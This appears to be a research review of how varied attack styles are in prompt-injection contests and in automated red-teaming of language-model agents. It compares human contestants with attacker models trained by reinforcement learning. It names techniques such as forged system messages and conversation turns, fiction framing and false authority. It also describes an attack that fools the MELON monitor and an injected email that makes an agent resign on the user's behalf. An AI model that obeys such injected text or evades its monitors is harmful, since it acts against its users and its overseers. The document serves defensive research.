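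Other organisers have rewarded difficult or interesting attacks. In LLMail-Inject, teams earned bonus points for solving a challenge early and for solving one that few others could, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), from Microsoft's security response team (MSRC). The bonus for rarely solved challenges indirectly encourages new methods, because familiar methods tend to fail on them. For a small contest at a hacker conference, Gray Swan offers four $250 prizes for the attacks that judges like best and tells entrants that more interesting attacks are better (*DEF CON 33*).

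The rules in the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, could discourage experimentation. They break ties by the share of a participant's submissions that succeeded. Failed attempts carry no direct penalty, but someone who experiments a lot can lose a tie to someone who submits only what is likely to work.

This shows what a sensible participant would do under each set of rules, but it doesn't show how much the rules changed what people did. The contests also had different agents, tasks and entrants, so comparing their attacks would not isolate the effect of the prizes.

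### Learning from the same examples

People were copying one another's attacks before there were large prizes for attacking agents. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm. Many (the study's term for 7 to 13 interviewees) said other people's prompts inspired them. One, who had written a well-known blog post of examples, stressed that most of them were other people's work. A few very active users kept public collections that others could draw on.

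Inie and colleagues conclude that attacking models is a team effort even when the attackers don't belong to a team. Their method probably exaggerates this, because they first approached the people most active in online discussions and then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Someone who attacked models alone and never posted about it was unlikely to be included.

They also describe a study by Yu and colleagues, who sorted attempts by 92 people from different backgrounds to get around models' restrictions into three themes. One theme was imitating existing prompts. The participants included novices, so copying is not confined to a small group of enthusiasts, although their summary does not give the share of attempts that were imitations.

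Paid contests make participants less likely to copy each other. The 2025 rules required them to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended, and anyone competing for a bonus already had a reason not to share. But participants could still reuse their own attacks, which fits the later contest, where four of the five widely reusable templates came from one person each.

General techniques spread more easily than exact texts. According to Croft, nearly 7,000 members share tactics on Gray Swan's chat server. Clovis Mint and Walls both describe writing a fake ending to the document that contained their text, then adding an invented conversation. They may have learned this from the same sources, or each may have discovered independently that it works. Both say it works because the models are not sensitive enough to formatting to detect the forgery.

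Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants in their contest may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same techniques. They did not test this explanation. It may account only for the one template that several people used, or it may account for a general resemblance between the templates.

AI assistants may be another shared source of methods. Clovis Mint asked Claude to write his 4,225-word prompt. If many participants ask the same few models for help, their attacks may become more alike even if they never read each other's work.

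### Who takes part

The people who do well in these contests often have similar backgrounds. Two of the top four teams in LLMail-Inject came from the security company Trend Micro, and one of them told MSRC that its experience building prompt injection detectors had given it a significant early advantage. Such experience teaches people which attacks are already known. But another of the four winners said the contest required little specialist knowledge.

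Of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed, 24 were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to take part. Occupations were more varied, from senior scientists and a game designer to an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. The study does not compare the methods of these groups, so it is not evidence that a more balanced sample would have used other attacks.

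Winners can also influence later contests. Croft writes that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners to work on red teaming and task design. They know how attackers think, but they may design tasks that suit the methods they used. The 2025 contest tried to attract new people by offering $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed. That was about 3% of the prize money, and a newcomer could earn the $100 by succeeding once with a borrowed method.

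In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions themselves to fool a fixed model. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. They kept a rough list of what worked best, and their five favourite strategies included exploiting what a question implies without stating it and asking a question as a five-year-old would. People with other training, such as accountants or nurses, might have come up with other strategies.

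The writers also learned from the model. They noticed that it preferred short answers, and that the scoring software often accepted an incomplete answer as correct. So they began asking for the "full" location or the "full" answer, which the model tended not to give. When one person wrote alone, the success rate rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. The sample is small, but it shows how writers can develop favourite strategies from their own successes, without copying strangers.

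The three writers had similar training, but when each rated how likely every question was to fool the model, their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately. Even a small team of specialists may therefore disagree about what is worth trying, and an organiser could use that disagreement by having them work separately. Working together was also slower. One person took 26 minutes of session time per success, pairs took 46, and all three together took 73.

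### Making attackers try something else

An organiser can also ask for variety directly, or block attacks that people have already used. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked earlier attacks and also removed the special markers that top teams had used to forge a new turn in the conversation, which ruled out one way of carrying out a popular style.

The attacks did change between the two phases. The original text classifier caught 60% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool, but only 43% of those from the second phase. This drop is weak evidence of new methods, because a text classifier reacts to wording and rewording alone could explain it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also changed the detectors and the assistant's instructions at the same time, and they say they cannot separate the effects of these changes on the success rate.

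Romero Diaz and colleagues propose a gentler approach: showing writers which kinds of question are scarce in the model's training data, on the screen where they write. This would direct writers towards gaps instead of only blocking old methods. Romero Diaz and colleagues also recommend that the software store each strategy with its success rate. That would help people fool the model more often, but it would probably draw them towards the same few highly ranked strategies.

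### One shared weakness or several

The best evidence for a shared weakness is that attacks written for one model often work on another, which researchers call transfer. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025 and concluded that models share underlying vulnerabilities.

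Transfer shows that models share weaknesses, but not how many. Five separate weaknesses, each present in every model, would produce just as much transfer as one. The results in the other direction fit several weaknesses better, since none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen3 VL may have additional weaknesses that the stronger model lacks. The two models may also have the same weakness, with Claude Opus 4.5 failing only against more skilful versions of the attack.

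Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack systems already trained to resist attacks, and most of its attempts were disguised as system-level messages, a method human attackers also use. The model had no contest chat server to learn from, so this overlap suggests that the method suits the target. But the model had presumably been trained on human writing about such attacks, and its training rewarded success much as a prize does.

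The popularity of styles is harder to explain by a shared weakness. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, people used the most popular style 60 times as often as repetition, although both had the same success rate. If people had simply followed the models' weaknesses, the two styles should have been about equally common. Most attempts combined several styles, but a gap this large still suggests that habit or shared knowledge also plays a part.

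The number of weaknesses, like the number of styles, depends on how broadly one defines them. Every successful indirect injection works because the agent obeys text it should have treated as information, so under a definition that broad, all the attacks exploit the same weakness.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true, and they reinforce one another. A weakness common to many models makes reuse profitable, and the resulting successes give other people something to copy. But they predict different results when an organiser changes one thing at a time:

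| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Pay some people for each success and others for styles new to the contest | People paid for new styles use more of them |
| Shared knowledge | Show earlier attacks to some newcomers but not to others | Newcomers who saw them start with fewer styles |
| Similar participants | Recruit from other professions and language groups under the same rules | The new recruits bring styles that regulars did not use |
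| A shared weakness | Test equal numbers of carefully written attacks in every style | Only the common styles work |

None of the contests described here assigned its prize rules at random. An organiser who tried this would have to plan for uneven participation, because when 50 people produce 88% of the activity, a few prolific attackers in the same group could decide the result. The organiser could reduce this risk by pairing people with similar records in earlier contests and assigning one of each pair to each prize rule.

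The public LLMail-Inject data include a team identifier and a time for each attempt, so researchers could answer part of this question without another contest by comparing newcomers' first attempts with their later ones. A newcomer's first attempts come before any feedback from the agent, so they mostly reflect what that person already knew. If these first attempts are already concentrated in a few styles, the agent's weaknesses cannot be the immediate cause. If newcomers start with many styles and narrow down after their first successes, the target and the prizes become more likely explanations.

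## Whether attack-writing models produce more varied attacks

Having a language model write the attacks may not free a company from the habits of human attackers. Language models are trained on human writing and have recurring patterns of their own, and training one to write successful attacks tends to make its attacks more alike. Still, a model can write thousands of attacks a day, and competition for prizes doesn't influence what it writes.

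### Models repeat themselves too

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models from different companies (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) the same instructions that crowdworkers had received for SNLI, the dataset of hypotheses about photo captions. Each model wrote about 134,000 hypotheses for training. Proebsting and Poliak then ran the hypothesis-only test, in which random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

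| Classifier trained on | Tested on people's sentences | On Llama 2's | On Mistral's | On GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's sentences | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2's | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral's | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4's | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Model-written sentences revealed the answer more often than human-written ones. Classifiers trained and tested on the same model's sentences scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% for the classifier trained and tested on human sentences. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also scored 68% to 81% on another model's, so the three models share many patterns, and mixing their output would not remove them. The classifier trained on human sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences than on human ones, so GPT-4 apparently uses some of the same shortcuts as people, but more consistently.

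GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. That is more than a fifth of them, since contradictions make up a third of its hypotheses, or about 44,500. Other giveaway words came from the instructions, much as SNLI's worked example seems to have primed the crowdworkers.

These three models date from 2023, and their task did not involve fooling anyone. But the result suggests that thousands of texts from one model with one set of instructions are more like the work of a single prolific writer than of a crowd.

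### How a reward for success narrows the attacks

Developers usually train attack-writing models by reinforcement learning, which gives each attack a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to write those that scored well. In a common version, group-relative training, the model writes a group of attacks for the same request. Each attack's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

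Suppose a model writes 16 attacks for one request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If four attacks work, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The total advantage for each style shows which styles the update favours. The second group shows what might happen later, after the model has stopped using false authority and become better at fiction.

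| | Style | Attacks | Successes | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | Present the request as fiction | 8 | 3 | +2.3 |
| | Ask for the content in another format | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Claim authority | 4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| Later group | Present the request as fiction | 12 | 6 | +1.5 |
| | Ask for the content in another format | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |

Asking for another format works a quarter of the time in both groups. In the early group, that equals the average success rate, so training neither encourages nor discourages the style. In the later group, the average has risen to 44%, so training discourages the style even though it works as well as before. A style that succeeds early therefore displaces others that would still have revealed weaknesses in the target.

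The model can also lose one of two equally successful styles. On average, training favours neither, but nothing restores the balance if one becomes more common by chance. Once the model stops writing a style, that style can't earn reward. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero and the model stops changing, even if all 16 use the same method.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give a similar explanation for the narrowing they saw with an older training method. Training reinforces the first few attacks that work, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to try others.

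### Three runs that rewarded only success

Tava (2026) followed this process through three training runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was a smaller chat model. The attacker received a reward only for success. After every two updates to the attacker, the target trained on some of the successful attacks to learn to refuse them.

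After every update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests kept out of its training. The table shows the average embedding distance between attacks for the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker, so 1 means no change.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early high point of the ratio | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Ratio after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
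| Ratio after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Ratio after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

By the end of training, the attacks were 37% to 39% less spread out, and success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, the attacks first became more spread out. Only about 4% of training attacks worked during the first three updates, so the attacker probably had little to converge on. Someone who checked run 1 after eight updates would have concluded that training increased variety.

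Part of the decline may come from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. In runs 1 and 3, the average attack roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This correction is incomplete because nearly all the late attacks in runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest category, which had no upper limit. Run 2 is better evidence that the attacks really became less varied, since they grew only 16% longer and still lost as much spread as those in the other runs.

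The most common attack style also changed. Software sorted the successful training attacks into seven families. Fiction and other hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. Before training, 13 of the attacker's 20 successes were requests for another format, so training partly replaced one dominant style with another.

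Runs 1 and 3 lost the same amount of spread but ended with very different mixes of styles. In run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79% of the final successes. In run 3 it made up 32%, and three other families made up 17% to 30% each. Tava's entropy figures convert to about 2 effective styles for run 1 over its last four updates, and 3.5 to 4.4 for run 3 throughout training. The attacks in run 3 seem to have become more alike within each style without losing styles. However, no person checked the style labels, and the software assigned them with the same embeddings used to measure the spread.

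The experiment has other limits. It used requests to a chat model, so it doesn't show how attacks on agents would change. All three runs used the same 26 test requests, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing the results of the 22nd update, which may have made the final figures look a little more decisive. No run rewarded the attacker for attacks unlike its earlier ones, so the experiment can't show whether such a diversity reward would have prevented the narrowing.

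### Making the wording more random

Tava was reproducing a result from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker from the same model family against GPT-4.1. After 200 steps, that attacker almost always presented the forbidden request as material for a thriller or a crime novel. The reward may have contributed, because it also scored how well each attack followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Tava gave the attacker no strategy, and two of the three runs still ended up relying mainly on hypothetical framing. The preference may be specific to this model family, or the framing may work on many targets.

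Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by keeping the attacker's word choice less predictable. One method rewarded the attacker for using less predictable words at the start of an attack whenever its writing became too predictable. The other adjusted how much each word influenced training to keep predictability about the same.

| | No remedy | Pay for unpredictable words | Adjust each word's influence |
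|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Rewarding the attacker for unpredictable words raised the distance slightly and lowered its success rate by ten points. The attacker now mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Increasing the maximum reward for unpredictable words by half made the attacks incoherent. The other remedy changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful reward has to distinguish between strategies, because a model can vary its wording while using the same method.

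The narrow attacks may also have limited what the target learned. After a target was trained against a similar attacker, the success rate of one collection of attacks fell from 24% to 2%. The success rate of another collection, made up of older attacks that people had shared online, fell only from 39% to about 25%.

### Paying for new attacks

Hong and colleagues added two novelty scores to the reward for success. One falls when an attack shares runs of words with the model's earlier attacks, and the other falls when the attack's embedding is close to those of earlier attacks. The reward for an attack therefore drops each time the model repeats it, which pushes the model toward different attacks. Hong and colleagues also included a small bonus for randomness, which had little effect by itself.

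They tested this with a very small attacker model of 137 million parameters. In one task, the attacker extended film reviews to make the target model continue them with offensive text. Its attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained only for success, and they worked about as often. Against models that follow instructions, its attacks were also more varied and worked more often, because trying a greater variety of attacks helped it find weaknesses it would otherwise have missed.

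The same attacker also found 196 prompts that drew answers rated as toxic from a version of Llama 2 that had given no toxic answers in its developer's own test. But the published examples suggest that some were false successes. In one, a harmless question about what a child can do for a parent received the strange answer that children can't support anyone, which the classifier rated as 85% likely to be toxic. When the classifier is unreliable, a diversity reward can train a model to find new ways to trigger classifier errors instead of new ways to attack the target.

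Hong and colleagues warn that the weight of the novelty scores needs tuning so that they don't outweigh success. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents a related method, found that rewards for distance from earlier attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). First, they had a language model generate thousands of varied goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. For example, if the goal were to make the target urge the user to exercise, the question would be whether its answer does so. They then trained the attacker on these goals, with a further reward for staying close to an example attack for each one.

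Second, the attacker wrote several attacks in a row for the same goal and received a higher reward if each differed from the most similar earlier attack. Beutel and colleagues wanted this reward to reflect style, since the goals already varied. They estimated which parts of an embedding represent the goal, removed them, and measured the distance between attacks using what was left. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make an attack score as different by adding irrelevant text.

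The table gives the success rate of each method and the average distance in style, first for requests that break a chat model's safety rules and then for indirect prompt injections:

| Training | Forbidden requests: success | Style distance | Injections: success | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with one example to follow | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.05 | | |
| Success and Hong's novelty scores | 69% | 0.21 | | |
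| Generated goals | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Generated goals, reward for new attacks | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Generated goals, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

Training for success alone produced almost identical attacks. The full method produced a style distance nearly ten times as large, and its attacks still succeeded 79% of the time. Generated goals account for about 60% of that increase in distance, and the reward for new styles accounts for most of the rest. However, the attacker in the last row has an advantage because the researchers trained it on the same kind of distance they used to judge it.

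The reward for new styles made less difference for injections. It raised the style distance from 0.56 to 0.62, but the first figure varied by 0.15 between training runs, so the increase could be chance. The blank cells are for methods that need one general test of success, which doesn't exist for injections because an answer that is wrong for one user may be right for another.

The attackers also didn't always pursue the goals they were given. For forbidden requests, only 3% of attacks from the two methods that rewarded novelty achieved their assigned goal, compared with 15% from the method that used generated goals alone. Most of the other successful attacks made the target break a different rule. This probably reduced the benefit of having so many different goals.

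### When a diversity reward makes training fail

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could handle goals absent from its training. The attack goals included malware and data leaks as well as offensive content. For each attack, the instructions suggested a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request. Training without a diversity reward raised the average success rate on unfamiliar goals from 21% to 29%.

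Adding a diversity reward gave mixed results. With one combination of settings, the attacker did slightly worse on familiar goals but better on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. With the settings that had worked best without a diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacks almost never worked. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each combination only once. They weighted success and diversity equally, and a smaller weight on diversity might have prevented the collapse.

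The reward's design may also have been a problem, because it compared each new attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model, not with the attacker's own recent attacks. An attacker could keep earning the reward by repeating one unusual attack. This didn't always happen, since the attacks became more varied in the successful run. But when the researchers read those attacks, they found no features that didn't also appear in attacks from models trained without the reward.

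They also found that the more successful of their trained attackers wrote more varied attacks, so success doesn't always come at the expense of variety. Varied instructions are a likely reason. If every prompt suggests a different disguise, an attacker can improve at using all of them and is less likely to settle on one. Beutel and colleagues' generated goals probably helped in a similar way.

Researchers can also change the target so that old attacks stop earning rewards. *Active Attacks* reports that even training methods designed for diversity often settle on a few kinds of attack. Its method therefore periodically retrains the target on the attacks already found, which pushes the attacker to find different ones. Retraining does not guarantee variety, since Tava's target also learned from successful attacks and the attacks still became less varied.

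### Keeping the best attack of every kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) instead stores attacks in a grid, where each row is a type of harm, each column is a style, and each cell holds one attack. This way, a strong attack of one kind can't replace a weaker one of another.

Imagine a grid with two harms and three styles. Each number is the estimated probability that the attack works, and the search starts with three attacks:

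| Start | Role play | False authority | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak a private message | 0.60 | empty | 0.20 |
| Delete the calendar | empty | 0.50 | empty |

The program picks an attack from the grid and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell. If the cell is empty or the new attack is better than the one already there, the program keeps it. Four rounds might go as follows:

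1. The model rewrites the role-play attack on the private message to delete the calendar. It scores only 0.40, but the cell is empty, so it stays.
2. The model rewrites the false-authority attack on the calendar to leak the message. It scores 0.70 and fills another empty cell.
3. The model turns the role-play attack on the message into one that uses misspellings. It scores 0.10, less than the 0.20 already in that cell, so the program discards it.
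4. The model turns the new false-authority attack on the message into role play. It scores 0.65 and replaces the old attack, which scored 0.60.

| After four rounds | Role play | False authority | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak a private message | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Delete the calendar | 0.40 | 0.50 | empty |

The archive now covers five of the six cells, and its total score has risen from 1.30 to 2.45. An attacker trained only for success would have shifted towards attacks like the one that scored 0.70. The archive keeps weaker attacks because each is compared only with others in its own cell, and because a weak attack can be the starting point for a strong one in another cell.

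*RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out the basic rule used here, in which the attack with the higher score takes the cell. Rainbow Teaming instead uses the scores to choose which cell to aim for, and decides replacements by having a model compare the two attacks' results. It also checks how much wording a rewrite shares with its source, to rule out near copies.

The method depends on attacks being easy to adapt. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an attack written for one subject, such as planning a crime, may need only small changes to work for another, such as hacking. This makes the search efficient, but a full row or column of the grid may therefore contain many versions of one idea.

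### Training attackers to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming improves individual attacks but leaves the model that writes them unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead trained the attack-writing models, or attackers, using a grid of 14 harms and 11 styles. The program specifies a harm and a style for each attack, and the attacker gets a high reward only if the attack works and judges recognise both. The program divides the styles among four attackers and regularly reassigns each style, favouring attackers that already use it often. The attackers also keep learning from earlier attacks stored in the grid, so uncommon styles stay in their training.

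The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled when attacking three different models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Trained for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Taught to follow a requested harm and style, without reinforcement learning | 75% | 83% | 82% |
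| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training for success lowered coverage against all three targets. Coverage doesn't depend on embedding distance, so this result adds separate support for the explanation of narrowing. Much of the improvement came from asking for each combination. An attacker that had learned to follow such requests filled 75% to 83% of the cells without any reinforcement learning.

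The comparison is unfair because Rainbow Teaming started from a set of attacks that covered only 11% to 13% of the grid, while the trained attackers learned from an improved set that covered 32% to 37%. Rainbow Teaming might have done considerably better if it had started from the improved set.

Coverage also counts a cell as filled even if the attack is weak. On Llama 3.1, however, the average score per filled cell was about 0.69 for the full method and 0.72 for success-only training, so the extra cells held attacks of roughly the same quality. When Wang and colleagues had a different model reassign the styles, the full method's total scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained well ahead of the others. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although both used the same list of styles.

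### More distance or more cells, but not more styles

Wang and colleagues' objection to embeddings also applies to distance-based diversity rewards, which can reward greater distance between attacks even when the methods aren't new. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this kind of increase when their attacker replaced novels with screenplays. Beutel and colleagues describe attacks trained with Hong's novelty scores as "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their higher diversity scores. Distance can also fall without a similar drop in the number of styles, as in Tava's third run, where the effective number of styles stayed about the same. Researchers who use distance as a reward should therefore measure the result in some other way, preferably by having people label a sample.

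A grid avoids this problem by naming the styles in advance, but the search can cover only the listed styles. Wang and colleagues designed their list for harmful requests to chat models. It has no cell for a forged system prompt, which Dziemian and colleagues found in 30% of attempts in the indirect injection contest. A labeller would have to put such an attack under false authority or some other heading, so filling 98% of the grid would not show which kinds of forgery the attacker had tried, such as forged prompts, tool outputs or reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list could change the scores, and they leave testing this to future work.

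Combining the two approaches could offset the weaknesses of each. A grid can force an attacker to try every known style, while a diversity reward can encourage variation within each cell. People could then read the attacks that fit their cell least well, and might find a new style to add to the grid. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

### Attackers trained for agents

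Of these experiments, Beutel and colleagues' work on injections comes closest to an attack on an agent. They trained the attacker on instructions hidden in web pages and tested it on instructions hidden in the output of software tools, with 1,102 new goals. The best version succeeded 42% of the time, so what it learned on web pages carried over to tool output. But the goals were mild, such as adding a link or answering in a particular style, and the target only had to write a reply. An agent may resist more strongly when an attack tries to make it send money or delete a file, and different styles may work on it.

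Bullwinkel and colleagues list three more recent projects that trained attackers specifically for prompt injection using group-relative training: RL-Hammer (2025), AutoInject (2026) and PISmith (2026). Successful injections can be rare at first, so RL-Hammer and AutoInject give the attacker additional feedback to help it learn from failures, for example by using several targets or comparing attacks. However, rewarding partial success can still favour one attack that does well early. PISmith inspired Bullwinkel and colleagues to try rewarding unpredictable words in attacks on forbidden chat requests, which changed the wording more than the strategy.

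A grid for agents would need more dimensions than one for chat models. A natural basis would be the classification by He and colleagues, which sorts injections by harm, method and location. Location matters because the same forged notice might fail in an email and work in a calendar entry. The 27 styles from the indirect injection contest could supply the methods. With five harms and four locations, the grid would have 540 cells, and a program could try repeated instructions, which people used in fewer than 1% of attempts, as often as the most popular styles in the contest. This would correct for people's preference for certain styles, but the list of styles would still be limited to what people had already tried.

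## People and models compared, and working together

Suppose people find ten attack styles that work on an agent and models find eight, six of which people also found. The models add two new styles. They would have added none if people had found all eight, and eight if people had found none of them. The success rates could be the same in all three cases, so a company can't tell from them whether it needs both kinds of attacker.

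Overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many styles people and models both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked. In the example, six of the models' eight styles, or 75%, were already on the people's list. If people find about 75% of all working styles, their ten styles imply a total of about 13. People and models found 12 between them, so roughly one is still missing. This assumes that the two searches are independent. A model that has learned from human writing about attacks will tend to find the same styles as people, which makes the overlap too high and the estimate of missing styles too low.

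### Typed and automated attempts on one platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares people who typed their attacks with people who had a program send them. The data come from Crucible, a free site where the security company Dreadnode posts challenges such as making a chatbot reveal a secret. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, and about 2% of the attempts succeeded. Users who only typed solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5%. These rates count each user once per challenge, however many attempts the user made.

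Users chose whether to automate, and Mulla and colleagues warn that they automated more often on hard challenges. But the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Based on their solve rates on each challenge, typists would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the users who automated. The users who automated may still have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers labelled any session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated, so the label itself partly reflects determination.

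Programs also made many more attempts per session. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8 for manual ones, but 472.5 can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the paper's total. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, still nine times the manual average.

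The results for each challenge show how much people and automation overlapped in the targets they solved, but not in the styles they used. People who typed their attacks solved 28 of the 30 challenges, users with automation solved 29, and both groups solved 27. On one of the two challenges that only automation solved, about 17 people had tried typing attacks and all had failed. On the other, a program tried 614 times to read a hidden database table, and succeeded on the last attempt by misspelling the table's name and insisting that the request was allowed. Few people would have kept going after 613 failures, though a person could easily have thought of either trick.

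The programs ran methods that people had chosen, so this comparison is mostly about persistence. Mulla and colleagues don't report which styles each group used, but they do report that automation raised the success rate by 37 percentage points even for techniques they associate with human creativity. This suggests that a familiar method often works if someone tries enough versions of it.

### Hundreds of contestants against one automated search

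In the contest that rewarded short prompts, Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 people attack agents, some of which were protected by defences. They also ran an automated search against the same defences. In each round, one language model rewrote earlier attacks and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search kept the best attacks of different lengths and kinds for use in the next round, and could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

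Two of the defences change what the agent reads: spotlighting marks the trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. People produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. The automated search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios against each defence with three of the four models tested. With GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 47% of scenarios against spotlighting and 69% against prompt sandwiching. The human and automated results can't be compared directly because they measure different things, successful attacks and the share of scenarios broken.

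Contestants scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The counts of 265 and 178 don't include this extra condition, so they don't put people at a disadvantage. But the condition may have changed what people wrote, since they earned nothing for an attack that made the agent drop the user's request.

A fairer comparison covers the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 of them (69%). However, up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, while the search had one run, and its results varied a lot between runs. If a single run has a 30% chance of breaking a scenario, five independent runs have an 83% chance of breaking it at least once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded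 in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The paper gives much less detail about the kinds of attack. The search tried encodings, several languages, formats such as computer code and poems, and disguises such as system logs. Nasr and colleagues write that "at a glance" they saw no completely new strategy. They don't sort the human attacks by style or count how many styles the two sources shared, so it's unclear whether different methods or better versions of the same ones succeeded in the nine extra scenarios.

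The 16 successful search attacks printed in the appendix look much alike. Nearly all present the attacker's email as a required step, such as a log entry or a request for the full guest list. They look more alike partly because they share one goal. But people also commonly use this approach. In the indirect injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, about half of all attempts argued that the action was justified.

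The search found a more unusual attack when the researchers gave it a description of how a defence worked. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. The search soon produced attacks that told the agent to behave harmlessly when summarizing, and its success rate against one model rose from 76% to 95%. The contestants didn't know whether a defence was present, so information about the defence may matter more here than whether the attacker is a person or a model.

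### OpenAI's claim of new strategies

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its Atlas browser agent, which reads pages and clicks for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the model found "novel attack strategies that did not appear in our human red teaming campaign" or in outside reports. The model could test draft attacks in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before choosing one. OpenAI reports that the model's attacks could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used these attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent.

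The post doesn't list or count the new strategies, or explain how the company decided they were new. It also omits how many people took part in the human campaign and what they could see. Its one demonstration is an email with hidden instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. The harm is unusual, but the method is familiar, since by the post's own description the agent treats an instruction in an email as authoritative. So "strategy" may mean the harm or the sequence of steps rather than the attack style.

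Even if the styles were new to the company, people might have found them with more time. A style that people use in 1% of attempts has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 attempts. The model may also have seen more than human attackers could, because OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users.

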